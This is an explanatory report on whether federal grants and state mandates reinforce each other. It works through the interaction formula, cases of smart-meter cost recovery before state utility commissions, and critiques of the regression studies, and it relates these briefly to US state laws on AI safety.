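# Federal funding and state mandates in US AI safety policy: what smart meters and renewable energy suggest

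## Grants, mandates and the meaning of complementary policies

Two policies are complementary when their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. In the United States, Congress and federal agencies often fund an industry while the states impose legal duties on it. If a federal grant and a state mandate are complementary, each grant dollar achieves more in a state that has the mandate. If they are not, the two policies may duplicate each other's results.

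The question arises for artificial intelligence because of a finding about smart meters, which are electricity meters with two-way communication between customer and utility. Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Multi-level Governance, Smart Meter Adoption, and Utilities' Energy Efficiency Savings*, reported that federal funding and state legislative action together raised adoption by more than the sum of their separate effects. Zhou and Matisoff (2016), in *Advanced Metering Infrastructure Deployment in the United States*, had already found that federal money had a larger effect in states with more policies promoting the meters.

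AI safety policy has a similar split. Several states, including California and New York, have passed laws on the safety of the most capable AI models, while the federal government controls most of the public money for research. Nobody has measured whether federal money paired with state transparency or testing laws would yield more than either alone. The energy studies can suggest mechanisms to look for in AI, but a coefficient estimated from smart meter data can't be applied to AI developers. The energy evidence is also mixed, since federal money and state mandates can cancel each other out in renewable electricity.

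### The interaction formula

Let Y be the outcome that a government cares about, such as the percentage of homes with a smart meter. Four values of Y settle whether money and a mandate are complementary:

I = Y(both) − Y(money only) − Y(mandate only) + Y(neither)

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives this formula for the joint effect of two exposures in epidemiology. It subtracts the two separate effects, Y(money only) − Y(neither) and Y(mandate only) − Y(neither), from the joint effect, Y(both) − Y(neither). Y(neither) is subtracted once and added back twice, so the formula ends with + Y(neither). The policies are complementary when I is positive, additive when it is zero, and substitutes when it is negative.

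Suppose that 10% of homes in a state have smart meters. A federal grant alone would raise the figure to 20%, and a state order alone would raise it to 15%. If the two effects simply added up, both policies together would bring it to 25%. These invented numbers show what else could happen:

| Case | Neither | Money only | Mandate only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | 10 | 20 | 15 | 40 | +15 |
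| Additive | 10 | 20 | 15 | 25 | 0 |
| Substitutes | 10 | 20 | 15 | 22 | −3 |

In the complementary case, the grant might cover half the price of the meters while the state order lets utilities charge customers for the other half, so that projects go ahead which neither policy could have financed alone. In the additive case, the grant might go to rural utilities while the order binds only urban ones, so no utility is subject to both. In the last case, most of the grant goes to utilities that the order would have forced to buy meters anyway.

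One can also arrange the formula as a comparison of two effects of money. In the complementary case the grant adds 25 points where the mandate exists (40 − 15) and 10 points where it does not (20 − 10), and the difference is again 15. Regression studies estimate the quantity in this form. They fit an equation such as

Y = a + b × Money + c × Mandate + d × (Money × Mandate)

in which Money and Mandate are each 1 when the policy is present and 0 when it is absent. The equation gives a for neither policy, a + b for money only, a + c for the mandate only, and a + b + c + d for both. Put those four values into the formula for I and everything cancels except d. That coefficient is the interaction term.

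Economists mostly use "complementary" in the sense above. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on organisations, credits Milgrom and Roberts with the idea that doing more of one thing raises the return from doing more of another. But van den Bergh, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an effective climate-policy mix*, use the word for policies whose effects simply add up, and call the larger-than-additive case "positive synergy". They also distinguish ordinary substitutes from "backfire", where two policies together do worse than the better of them alone. In the example, backfire would mean that the share of homes with both policies in force was below 20%.

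Much writing on policy mixes compares a combination only with each policy alone, which is a weaker test than the formula requires. Scott and Stechemesser, in *Policy mixes outperform standalone measures in advancing emissions reductions*, describe an evaluation of 1,500 climate measures in 41 countries that identified 63 large cuts in emissions. Bans, building codes and subsidies tended to go with larger cuts when governments combined them with other instruments. This does not show that I is positive. In the substitutes row of the table, the combination reaches 22%, more than either the grant or the order achieves alone, even though each policy adds less than it would by itself.

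Whether an interaction is positive or negative can also depend on the scale used to measure it. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with lung cancer. The risk in their data was 0.11% for non-smokers without exposure to asbestos, 0.67% for non-smokers with exposure, 0.95% for smokers without it and 4.50% for smokers with it. In percentage points the interaction is positive, because smoking and asbestos together raised the risk by 2.99 points more than the sum of their separate increases. In ratios it is negative, because smoking alone multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, but the two together multiplied it by 40.9, well below the product of the separate ratios. If both factors have any effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales, so saying only that two policies "interact" conveys very little.

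The additive scale is the right one for deciding how to spend public money. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that multiplies the cure rate by 2.5 in two groups, but 100 doses would cure three extra patients in one group and six in the other. If only 100 doses are available, they should go to the second group. Likewise, a federal agency with a fixed sum for grants needs to know how many more meters or safety tests the money would yield in one state than in another.

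Whether two policies are complementary depends just as much on the outcome chosen. *Complementarities in Innovation Policy*, which used European data on obstacles to innovation, found that the evidence for complementarity depended on the pair of policies and on whether the aim was to get firms to start innovating or to get innovating firms to do more. An AI grant and a transparency law might likewise be complementary in increasing the number of safety tests that developers publish, which is much easier to count than accidents avoided, but not in preventing accidents.

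### Who governs electricity and AI

Federal power over electricity rests mainly on a 1935 statute. It gave a federal commission authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales (sales to companies that resell the power), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federalism and the Electricity Markets*. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) now holds that authority. The Department of Energy sets general policy and awards grants from money that Congress appropriates. States regulate retail service. A state utility commission approves utilities' investments, oversees the return they earn and sets what customers pay, according to the National Governors Association's *Electricity Markets*. A utility that wants to replace its meters therefore asks its state commission for cost recovery, which is permission to charge customers for the investment.

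Congress has sometimes pressed states to act without requiring a particular result. A 1978 federal law required state commissions to consider a list of standards for utilities. Mississippi and its commission sued, and a district court struck the provisions down. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in 1982, holding that a duty to consider federal standards does not infringe state sovereignty under the Tenth Amendment (Environmental Law Reporter, 1982). Zhou and Matisoff note that the federal government also never set a compliance target for smart meters and relied on financial incentives.

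AI policy involves different actors. Congress appropriates research money and can pass laws that displace state ones, which is called preemption. Federal agencies fund research and test models. States legislate under their general powers over business and consumer protection. Developers decide what to train and when to release it, and they fund this work largely with private capital. AI has no equivalent of a utility commission, since no state body approves a developer's investments or lets it pass the cost of safety work on to captive customers. Anyone applying lessons from smart meters to AI has to account for this difference.

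### Polycentric governance

The smart-meter studies draw on theory about overlapping governments. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the term "polycentric" in 1961, when many scholars regarded the many small governments in American metropolitan areas as chaotic. *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (Elinor Ostrom, 2010) quotes their definition: "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". Such centres may still function as a system if they compete, make contracts or take their disputes to a common authority. The paper cites studies of policing in 80 metropolitan areas, where many departments operated side by side but rarely duplicated a service for the same residents. On this view, small units experiment and contribute local knowledge, while large ones can deal with free riders and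 fund science. Gao and Zhang take their framework from multi-level governance, a closely related idea that came out of research on the European Union in the early 1990s.

Ostrom acknowledges the weaknesses of polycentric governance. Regulated activity can move to places with looser rules, unqualified consultants can certify results they have barely examined, and firms that develop new technology may face higher costs when rules differ between regions. AI companies make much the same complaint about state laws. The theory also does not predict the sign of I. Both smart-meter studies cite earlier work on environmental federalism for the point that one government's policy may strengthen or weaken another's. Polycentric theory gives a reason to look for an interaction, but determining its direction requires data on particular policies.

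### Three kinds of mandate

A mandate is a legal duty set by a state, and its form largely determines what funding can add to it.

The lightest kind of mandate is a duty to plan or disclose. The state policies that Zhou and Matisoff counted included orders directing utilities to consider installing smart meters and requirements to file a deployment plan. An AI transparency law, which makes developers publish safety plans or report incidents, is a similar mandate. These duties make a company consider a question and disclose its answer publicly, but they don't require a particular outcome, so funding can still change what the company does next.

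Funding has much less room to change the outcome when a mandate sets a fixed quantity. The standard example is the renewable portfolio standard, a state rule that a set share of electricity sold must come from renewable sources. Fischer and Preonas (2010), in *Combining Policies for Renewable Energy*, counted such rules in 35 states and the District of Columbia. The quota is binding if the required share is higher than the market would supply without the rule. A binding quota, rather than the subsidy, tends to determine how much renewable power gets built, and extra money mostly makes compliance cheaper. By contrast, Fischer and Preonas find that the cumulative effects of fixed-rate taxes and subsidies are "largely additive".

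Finally, a state can impose a duty to pass a test. Fuel-efficiency standards for cars do this, as do the rules of some utility commissions that approve smart meters only if a cost-benefit analysis is positive. A grant can help a project pass if it would otherwise narrowly fail, but doesn't change the result for one that would pass anyway. An AI testing law may require a developer to undergo a test or audit without requiring any particular result. If the findings must be made public, such a law works more like a duty to disclose.

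### Three recipients of money

Federal money can go to firms. The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, for example, funded smart-meter grants to investor-owned utilities. Gao and Zhang report that Central Maine Power received $95.9 million between 2010 and 2014. Such grants lower the firm's own cost of doing what a state wants, so they can interact with a mandate directly, within a single investment decision.

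When the federal government gives money to states, it acts through another government. In Gao and Zhang's example of health insurance, the federal government pays most of the cost of subsidised coverage and sets minimum rules for the market, while states manage their own Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes, and may run their own insurance marketplaces. A state could use federal money to hire the engineers or inspectors needed for a mandate. Congress can also attach funding conditions, which a state must accept to receive the money. These conditions can either support a state mandate or discourage it.

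The remaining route is to pay public bodies for work that everyone can use. A 2007 law gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), together with FERC, the job of developing smart grid standards, and NIST published its first framework in 2010. NIST now also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. Every developer can use a sound test method from a public laboratory, and any state can write it into law, whereas a grant to a utility pays only for that utility's meters.

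## How federal grants and state orders paid for smart meters

### From a duty to consider to a $4.5 billion budget

Congress required the states to consider smart meters four years before it offered much money for them. Section 1252 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 added time-based metering to the standards that state commissions had to consider under the 1978 law. A time-based meter records when a customer uses electricity, so the utility can charge more in the hours when power is expensive. States could decline the standard after considering it, and most did. They preferred to judge each utility's plan separately, according to *Smart Grid Legislative and Regulatory Policies and Case Studies* (2011), a survey by the Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistical agency.

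The Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 made grid modernisation a national policy but again left the decision to the states. It required them, in the words of the California Public Utilities Commission, "to consider imposing certain requirements and authorizing certain expenditures". When the grants arrived, NIST had not finished its interoperability standards under the same law, which were meant to let one manufacturer's meter exchange data with another's network equipment and software. In the meantime, FERC's *Smart Grid Policy* (2009) named priorities for the standards and offered interim rate terms to encourage investment.

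The Recovery Act of 2009 then gave the Department of Energy $4.5 billion for the grid. The department put $3.4 billion into Smart Grid Investment Grants, known here as Recovery Act grants, for projects that ran from 2010 to 2015 (U.S. Department of Energy, *Smart Grid Investment Grant (SGIG) Program Final Report*, 2016). Recipients had to cover at least half the cost of each project, and their share brought total investment to about $8 billion across 99 projects (U.S. Department of Energy, *The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act Smart Grid Highlights*, 2014). State commissions received a little over $44 million of Recovery Act money to hire and train staff, because the government expected a rush of utility requests (*$44 Million for State Public Utility Commissions*).

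### One project from application to installation

Central Maine Power serves more than 600,000 customers and wanted to replace all their meters. Applying for a grant was voluntary, so the company was the first actor that could have stopped the project. In practice, it also had to charge its customers for its half of the cost, which only the Maine Public Utilities Commission could allow.

In July 2009, before the federal government acted, the commission approved the installation on condition that the company won a federal grant, according to the Edison Electric Institute's *EEI Summary of State Regulatory Smart Grid Decisions* (2011), a state-by-state list from the trade association of investor-owned utilities. The department later awarded the company $95.9 million.

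The award left open who would pay the rest. The commission held a hearing in January 2010 to decide whether the benefits would outweigh a cost of about $190 million. Its chair, Sharon Reishus, expected customers to save $25 million over 20 years from cheaper operations alone, and said the grant "ensures benefits for customers" (NS Energy, 2010). The commission approved the project, spread the customers' share evenly over the 22-year life of the investment, and let the company keep recovering the value of the old meters it removed. Without that permission, the company might have had to write off equipment that still worked.

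Later figures suggest how much the grant mattered to this decision. The new meters saved about $6.7 million in operating costs in 2013, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Smart Meter Investments Yield Positive Results in Maine* (2014). Over 20 years that would be $134 million, ignoring interest and inflation. The grant covered all but $100 million of the project's $195.9 million budget. Operating savings alone would therefore have covered the remaining cost, but not the full budget. The commission also counted savings on the supply of power, so the project might have passed its test even without the grant.

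Towns and customers could still resist the meters. The company contacted 320 municipalities and held 140 briefings before installation, and one town imposed a moratorium that it later lifted. In 2011 the commission ordered the company to let customers opt out. Keeping an old meter cost $40 upfront and $12 a month, and by January 2014 only 1.4% of customers had opted out. Some opponents went to court on health and safety grounds and fought for more than five years, until Maine's highest court upheld the commission in 2016 (Verrill's *Maine Supreme Judicial Court Affirms MPUC's Finding*). None of this slowed adoption much. By 2011, 84% of Maine's meters were smart meters, the highest share of any state, against a national average of just over 23%, according to the EIA.

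### What the states ordered

The map in the EIA survey counted a state as having adopted smart-meter requirements whether its commission had ordered utilities to install meters or had only told them to file a plan. California's commission, for example, carried out a 2009 state law by requiring utilities to file plans by July 2011. The plans had to include estimates of costs and benefits, a security strategy and measures of progress.

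Louisiana's commission required a utility to show that the benefits of its metering system outweighed the costs. In return, the commission would treat the decision to install it as prudent. That promise was valuable because a commission can refuse to let a utility recover imprudent spending years after the money is spent. Maryland's commission instead decided in 2007 that any new system must serve all of a utility's customers, deliver hourly readings once a day and communicate in both directions.

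As installation spread, states began writing rules to protect customers. By late 2011 California, Colorado and Oklahoma had made significant progress on privacy rules for meter data, and twelve other states were working on theirs. Maine was the only state with a finished opt-out law, though three others had proposals pending.

States also made rules about prices, which may have affected the benefits of smart meters more than any other kind of order. Massachusetts regulators rejected a pilot by Western Massachusetts Electric in 2009 partly because it lacked the time-varying prices that a state law required. Baltimore Gas and Electric later used this kind of pricing, offering customers $1.25 for every kilowatt-hour they saved during peak events and selling the reduction in demand on the wholesale market. The Department of Energy put the resulting market benefits at $326.3 million, compared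 with $9.2 million in operational savings. Central Maine Power was still only planning time-based rates in early 2014, a difference that a count of installed meters would not show.

Few of these state orders required a utility to install a fixed number of meters by a given date, so federal money could still change how many it installed.

### Maryland's commission refuses, then agrees

Baltimore Gas and Electric won a $200 million federal grant for smart meters in October 2009, the largest award to any utility. The Maryland Public Service Commission rejected the project in June 2010 because customers would carry the financial and technological risks, according to Power Magazine's *Maryland PSC Denies BGE's Stimulus-Funded Smart Meter Request*. The company had wanted to charge customers through a surcharge and put them on compulsory time-of-use rates.

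The grant looked less generous from the customers' side, because it would cover only about 16% of the system's lifetime cost. According to the Maryland Public Service Commission's *2010 Annual Report*, the system would cost $835 million over its life, including $194 million to operate it, and only $136 million of the grant would go towards the meters.

The company submitted a revised plan, and the commission approved it in August, a few days before the Department of Energy's deadline for deciding whether to redirect the grant (*Maryland PSC Approves BGE Smart Grid Plan With Caveat*, 2010). Time-of-use rates became optional. More importantly, the commission refused any surcharge during installation. The company could record its costs and ask to recover them in a rate case after installation was finished, so its shareholders now carried much of the risk. It accepted these terms and kept the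 grant, as Richman (2010) reported on a blog that followed the case.

That risk was real in Maryland, where the Public Service Commission reviewed the project in 2016, after the grant programme had ended. Much of the commission's *Order No. 87591* concerns the costs and benefits of the meters. Chang, an expert witness in the case, testified that the project was not cost-effective and asked the commission to disallow $193 million. One of Chang's objections was that $248 million of the benefits the company expected in power markets depended on a programme that consisted mainly of paper reports mailed to customers.

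Pepco and Delmarva Power, two other Maryland utilities, provide a closer comparison because they had the same parent company and had filed their proposals together. Pepco won a grant, $68.3 million of which went towards meters in Maryland, and the commission conditionally approved its $137.7 million project in September 2010. Delmarva did not win a grant, and in the same order the commission put off a decision on Delmarva's $51 million project. The two utilities differed in size and territory, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the commission said the main reason for the delay was the missing grant, without which the company could not show that the meters were cost-effective.

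### New York and Sacramento

In 2008, New York's Public Service Commission turned down proposals to spend billions on smart meters and suggested small pilots instead, according to PULP Network (2009), a consumer group critical of the meters. The commission changed its position because federal money was available. In July 2009, before the Department of Energy had chosen any projects, the commission agreed that customers would pay half the cost of a list of smart-grid projects if the federal government paid the other half. Customers would start paying for each project only when it was complete. The commission's chairman, Garry Brown, expected utilities to have a better chance of winning grants if they had already secured their own share (NS Energy, 2009).

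Despite the state's commitment to pay half, National Grid's $250 million project in upstate New York was not among those that President Obama announced that October (PULP Network). The commission had approved $145 million of customer money for National Grid's projects, but without the federal half, it approved only $21.3 million in October 2010.

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District is a public utility that sets its own rates, so it did not have to bargain with a state commission. It used a Recovery Act grant to modernise its network. Luong (2024), in *Innovating Smart Grid*, gathered accounts from former members of the project team and found that the obstacles were internal: tight resources, separate business units and an organisation averse to risk. Luong works for the utility, so the favourable picture of how the team overcame these obstacles deserves some caution. But the case shows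 that a grant could pay for smart meters without a matching state order.

### How one policy could raise the other's yield

The simplest way a grant could help a state policy is by lowering capital costs. This is apparently how Pepco's project passed Maryland's cost-benefit review.

The help also runs in the other direction, through the matching rule. Suppose the department offers $100 million for a $200 million project. If the commission refuses cost recovery and shareholders won't pay, the utility can't use the federal money either. In the notation of the interaction formula, Y(money only) then equals Y(neither), and the formula shrinks to

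I = Y(both) − Y(mandate only)

The interaction between a federal grant and state approval is positive whenever the grant adds any meters in a state that has agreed to cost recovery. This follows almost automatically from the state's power of veto. It shows that state permission was necessary, but it is weak evidence on whether a duty to file a plan or protect customers' data makes a grant more effective.

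A commission that approves smart meters too early may leave customers paying for obsolete equipment. Maine's Public Advocate, who represents customers, made this argument against Bangor Hydro's meters, saying that the technology was still evolving. Shared technical standards reduce this risk, and in 2011 New York's commission told utilities to build their projects on existing standards.

Finally, the federal and state governments could each reduce the risk created by the other. The Department of Energy says that its grants removed some of "the risk of being first", which made approval easier for a cautious commission to defend. A commission could promise in advance that a utility would recover its costs from customers, as California's did when it let San Diego Gas & Electric recover $572 million without a later review of whether the spending was reasonable. Consumer advocates in California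 opposed a proposal to relax the state's scrutiny of projects that had won federal money, because it set no limit on what customers might pay (California Public Utilities Commission).

The Edison Electric Institute's list contains cases that fit these channels and others that don't:

| Utility | Federal grant | What the state commission did |
|---|---|---|
| NV Energy, Nevada | $138m | Approved the project in 2010 and said it was probably not viable without the grant |
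| Dayton Power and Light, Ohio | None | Let the company withdraw its plan in 2011; the company cited the lack of federal money among its reasons |
| CenterPoint, Texas | $200m, of which $150m for this project | Approved $640m in 2008, then in 2011 cut the installation period from five years to three and the customer surcharge from twelve years to six |
| AEP, Ohio | $75.2m | Halved the requested customer funding in 2009, from $64m to $32m, because federal money was available |
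| Bangor Hydro, Maine | Application failed | Made approval conditional on a grant in 2009, then approved the meters without one in 2010 |
| Duke Energy, Indiana | $200m across its service area | Rejected a $445m plan in 2009, shortly before the award, despite the company's warning that delay could cost it the money |

The Nevada and Dayton cases suggest that grants made projects possible. In Texas, the state had already approved the meters, so the grant sped up the work and lowered bills. AEP's grant came closer to replacing money that customers would have paid. Bangor Hydro's case shows that a regulator's stated conditions can't always be taken literally. The commission had said it would approve the meters only with a grant, but after a revised filing it decided they were worthwhile even without one.

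California is the largest counterexample. Between 2006 and 2008, the state's utility commission approved about $3.9 billion for smart meters at its three largest investor-owned utilities, more than the entire federal grant programme that followed. A federal grant for meters in those utilities' territories could have added little to the number installed.

### After the grants

Grant-funded projects had installed 16.3 million smart meters by June 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, equivalent to just over a quarter of the 58.5 million in operation the year before. Even some recipients had to find other money for much of their territory. Baltimore Gas and Electric, for example, had 1.25 million customers, but its grant covered only its first 575,000 electric meters.

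Adoption rose fastest while the grants were being spent, but it kept rising afterwards:

| Year | Smart meters | Share of all meters or customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7m | 4.7% | Luong, from FERC |
| 2011 | – | just over 23% | EIA |
| 2014 | 58.5m | 40.6% | FERC |
| 2016 | 71m | 47% | EIA |
| 2021 | 115.3m | 70.8% | Luong, from FERC |
| 2023 | 128.4m | 76.8% | American Public Power Association, from FERC |

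The 2023 figure comes from a December 2025 FERC staff report. The series can't show what the grants caused, because utilities were already installing meters before 2009 and the technology's price and quality also changed.

Some commissions still refused requests or disallowed costs after the department had made its awards. In July 2010 Hawaii's commission dismissed a request for a longer pilot after consumer groups objected that the pilot would reveal little about cost-effectiveness. In January 2011 Colorado's commission disallowed $16.6 million of Xcel Energy's costs for a smart-grid project on which spending had far exceeded the first estimate. A few months later, Illinois regulators rejected a surcharge that Commonwealth Edison wanted for future smart-grid work. By 2018 the trade publication Utility Dive was reporting that installation had slowed as doubts about cost-effectiveness grew.

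State policy largely explains the remaining gaps. The EIA has attributed differences between states to their laws and to whether regulators must approve cost recovery (Daily Energy Insider). In New Mexico, Massachusetts and Rhode Island, fewer than 15% of customers had smart meters when the trade publication Enlit reviewed the figures, although utilities in all three states had proposed or begun large installations. Elsewhere, the first generation of meters is wearing out. Hughes (2026) writes in *Every virtual megawatt needs a meter*, an article sponsored by the manufacturers' trade association, that utilities are about to replace millions of them. Each regulated utility will again need its commission to decide who pays.

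## What the smart-meter studies measured and how far they can be trusted

Gao and Zhang estimated a positive, statistically significant interaction between federal grants and state policies, and so did Zhou and Matisoff. But both estimates are imprecise, and some of the choices behind them could have produced a positive interaction even if the grants and the policies had worked independently.

### Gao and Zhang's estimate for utilities

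Gao and Zhang used the annual survey in which US utilities report their meters to the EIA. Their data cover 2,798 utilities from 2007 to 2020 and contain 20,038 observations, each for one utility in one year. The outcome is the percentage of a utility's residential customers with a smart meter. It averaged 33%, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. That is close to the maximum possible for that average, so at most utilities, either almost none or almost all residential customers must have had smart meters.

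A percentage can't fall below 0 or rise above 100, so Gao and Zhang fitted a Tobit model, a regression designed for outcomes that cluster at a limit. They added a random effect for each utility to account for lasting differences between utilities that the other variables don't explain. The grant variable is 1 in years when the utility had Recovery Act money and 0 otherwise. The state variable counts the state's actions on smart meters in the previous year. They chose the remaining controls with LASSO, a machine-learning method that drops variables with little predictive value. It kept income per head, electricity prices, the state's energy-efficiency score and whether the utility operated in the wholesale market.

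| Term | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | 4.030 | 0.601 |
| Each state action | 0.449 | 0.211 |
| Grant × state actions | 1.991 | 0.874 |

Gao and Zhang present these as marginal effects, in percentage points. For a utility with no grant in a state that has taken no action, a grant alone adds 4.03 points and one state action alone adds 0.45, which would total 4.48 if the effects were additive. In the model, the two together add 4.030 + 0.449 + 1.991 = 6.47 points. The extra 1.99 points is I in the interaction formula. A second state action would double it, under the model's assumption that every action strengthens the grant's effect by the same amount.

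A rough 95% interval for the interaction, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points. For a utility with 10,000 residential customers, which is near the typical size in the sample, that is about 30 to 370 extra smart meters. The interaction could therefore be almost as large as the effect of the grant itself or too small to matter much.

Even this interval is probably too narrow. All the utilities in a state share the same count of state actions, so the 2,798 utilities provide only about 50 separate policy histories. Researchers usually allow for this by clustering standard errors by state, but Gao and Zhang do not report doing so. A Tobit model is also nonlinear, so the interaction in percentage points depends on a utility's starting point, and a single coefficient can't fully describe it.

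Fewer than one observation in 200 can show directly what happened when a utility had a grant and its state had recently acted. Only 1.7% of observations, about 340, have a grant. The averages and correlations that Gao and Zhang report imply that states had taken roughly 90 counted actions in the years just before those observations.

### Zhou and Matisoff's estimate for states

Zhou and Matisoff studied the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 2007 to 2012, when the share of US meters that were smart meters rose from 1.7% to 28.2%. They had only 305 observations, but they used state fixed effects, which compare each state with itself over time and so remove lasting differences between states, such as geography or market structure. They also included terms for national trends but did not report them.

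The smart-meter studies measured grants in dollars per resident per year, spreading each award evenly over the life of its project. They counted policies promoting smart meters separately from policies on data security and privacy. They measured what they call regulatory uncertainty with a credit-style rating of each state commission from 1 to 9, where a high score means that utilities are less sure of recovering their costs.

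In a first model without interactions, each grant dollar per resident went with 0.757 points more adoption. A promotion policy went with 0.939 points more, but the standard error was 2.209, so the data showed no clear effect. The second model added the interactions:

| Term | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Grant dollars per resident | 0.273 | 0.406 |
| Promotion policies | 6.723 | 4.383 |
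| Regulatory uncertainty | −2.722 | 1.810 |
| Grant dollars × promotion policies | 0.393 | 0.160 |
| Regulatory uncertainty × promotion policies | −2.081 | 0.921 |
| Promotion policies × privacy policies | 4.868 | 1.358 |

On these figures, each grant dollar per resident is associated with 0.27 points of adoption in a state with no promotion policy, 0.67 points in a state with one and 1.06 points in a state with two. The 95% interval for the interaction, which is the increase in this association with each additional policy, is about 0.08 to 0.71 points.

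Neither grants nor promotion policies have a significant effect of their own in this model. Zhou and Matisoff conclude that interactions between governments "exclusively" created the spread of smart meters, but that claim is too strong. The estimated effect of a grant dollar in a state with no promotion policy is 0.273, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 1.1. That range includes both zero and the first model's estimate of 0.757, so grants may well have worked without any help from the states.

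The effect of a promotion policy depends on everything it interacts with. With no grant and no privacy policy, it is

6.723 − 2.081 × uncertainty

At the average uncertainty score of 4.96, this comes to −3.6 points. Taken literally, this means that a state that told its utilities to consider smart meters or file a plan for them ended up with fewer. The effect is positive only where the score is below about 3.2, in states whose commissions are unusually friendly to investors. Offsetting the loss with grant money would take about $9 per resident per year (3.6 ÷ 0.393). The average grant in the data was $1.76, though this includes the years before the grants began, and the maximum was $27.53.

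The −3.6 is too uncertain to rely on because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers, 6.7 and 10.3. If the errors in the two coefficients were unrelated, the 95% interval would run from about −16 to +9. The errors are probably related in a way that narrows this interval, but Zhou and Matisoff do not report the figure needed to calculate the narrower one. They suggest that investors in states with many promotion policies fear a reversal, which would make an unpredictable commission more damaging. That is possible, but the regression can't confirm it.

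The same coefficients show that two policies can be complementary by the formula and still produce no gain together. In a state with average uncertainty, no privacy policy, one promotion policy and $5 of grant money per resident, the money alone would add 1.4 points and the promotion policy alone would subtract 3.6. The interaction adds 2.0, so the state ends up 0.3 points below where it would have been with neither.

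### Two studies that tested no interaction

*A Spatial Analysis of Smart Meter Adoptions* (Gao, Fang and Zhang, 2022) used data from 48 states and the District of Columbia from 2007 to 2019 to test whether smart meter adoption spread across state borders. In a model that gave nearer states more weight, a one-point rise in adoption elsewhere was associated with a 0.26-point rise at home. In a model that considered only bordering states, the associated rise was 0.14 points. Earlier research on other technologies suggests this might happen because neighbouring firms share suppliers and skilled workers and can watch each other's results. If a grant to a utility in one state encourages utilities next door, comparing the two states will understate the grant's effect.

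Gao, Fang and Zhang found that each state action was associated with about 5 points more adoption, roughly ten times the figure in Gao and Zhang's later study. The two papers seem to count state actions differently. The earlier one uses a running total, which averages 1.22. In the later one, the average is only 0.16, which suggests that it counts new actions in a single year.

Their evidence on federal money is weaker than their abstract implies. The coefficient is positive in all five models, but it is significant at the 10% level in two and at the 5% level in none. In the plain model with state and year effects, one dollar of federal money per resident was associated with 0.07 points more adoption, less than a tenth of Zhou and Matisoff's first estimate.

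*The Early Diffusion of Smart Meters in the US Electric Power Industry* (Strong, 2017), a doctoral thesis, uses data on 1,805 utilities from 2007 to 2014 to estimate the chance that a utility without smart meters would begin installing them in a given year. In most years that chance was between 2% and 7%. Active state support, such as a mandate or guaranteed cost recovery, raised it by about 7 percentage points when Strong defined adoption as at least 5% or 10% of a utility's meters. When a single smart meter was enough to count, the estimated increase fell to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

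Strong could not include the grants in this model because every utility that won one went on to adopt, so the estimated effect of a grant would grow without limit. This also ruled out testing an interaction. Of the 81 utilities whose grants paid for smart meters, only one had any beforehand, and it had 200. Strong calculates that grant-funded meters made up roughly a third of the growth during the programme. Treating all of these meters as additional would assume that no recipient would have bought them anyway, which is doubtful for a company like CenterPoint, whose project Texas had already approved.

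| Study | Data | Federal money | State policy | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Zhang | 2,798 utilities, 2007–2020 | +4.0 points in grant years | +0.4 points per action | Positive |
| Zhou and Matisoff | 51 jurisdictions, 2007–2012 | +0.76 points per dollar per resident | No clear effect alone | Positive |
| Gao, Fang and Zhang | 49 jurisdictions, 2007–2019 | Positive but weak | About +5 points per action | Not tested |
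| Strong | 1,805 utilities, 2007–2014 | Could not estimate | +7 points in the yearly chance of adopting, in two of three models | Not tested |

### Who won the grants

The Department of Energy awarded the grants on merit, rather than by lottery as it would have in an experiment. It scored applicants' project plans, approach to cybersecurity and interoperability, and plans for collecting data, then adjusted the final selection to get a varied group of projects. A utility with a detailed plan and its commission's backing would presumably have scored well and also have installed meters sooner than others, with or without a grant.

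This matters for the interaction between grants and state policies as well as for the effect of grants. In states with more smart-meter policies, the utilities that won grants may have been unusually well prepared. New York's commission, for instance, had committed customers' money early, partly to help the state's utilities win. Grants would then appear to work better in states with more policies, even if the policies did not make each grant dollar more effective.

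Gao and Zhang report that before 2010, the utilities that later received grants had lower average adoption than the rest, and afterwards they had much higher adoption. So the department was not simply rewarding utilities that already had smart meters. But past adoption is a poor guide to which utilities were about to start installing them. Comparing grant winners with applicants that narrowly missed out would be more convincing, and none of the four studies does this. The closest is the comparison between Pepco and Delmarva in Maryland.

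The grants could also have influenced the state policies. Zhou and Matisoff think this unlikely, because the Recovery Act was a hurried response to the financial crisis, and they say their data do not support the idea. New York's change of position on smart meters is a counterexample. Zhou and Matisoff also describe a bias in the other direction, which would make state policies look less effective than they were. States may adopt promotion policies because their utilities aren't investing. Alabama, for example, declined the 2005 federal standard on time-based metering because its main utility already offered time-of-use rates and was installing smart meters.

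### How the studies coded grants and policies

Gao and Zhang's grant variable returns to 0 when the funding ends, although the meters stay in place. A hypothetical utility shows how this can mislead. It has no smart meters through 2009. With a grant from 2010 to 2012, it reaches 20%, then 50%, then 80% of its customers, and it reaches 100% in 2013. Adoption averages 50% in the grant years and 73% in the other eleven years between 2007 and 2020. Comparing the two periods therefore links the grant to lower adoption, even though the grant set off the whole installation.

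This may explain why the estimated effect of a grant is only 4 points, even though one recipient, Central Maine Power, replaced nearly all of its meters. It may also explain why Gao, Fang and Zhang, whose data run to 2019, found so little effect of federal money. Zhou and Matisoff's data stop in 2012 and include few years after a grant had ended. The same problem could affect the estimated interaction between grants and state actions. If states tended to act late in the grant period, when installation was well advanced, the timing alone would make the two look complementary.

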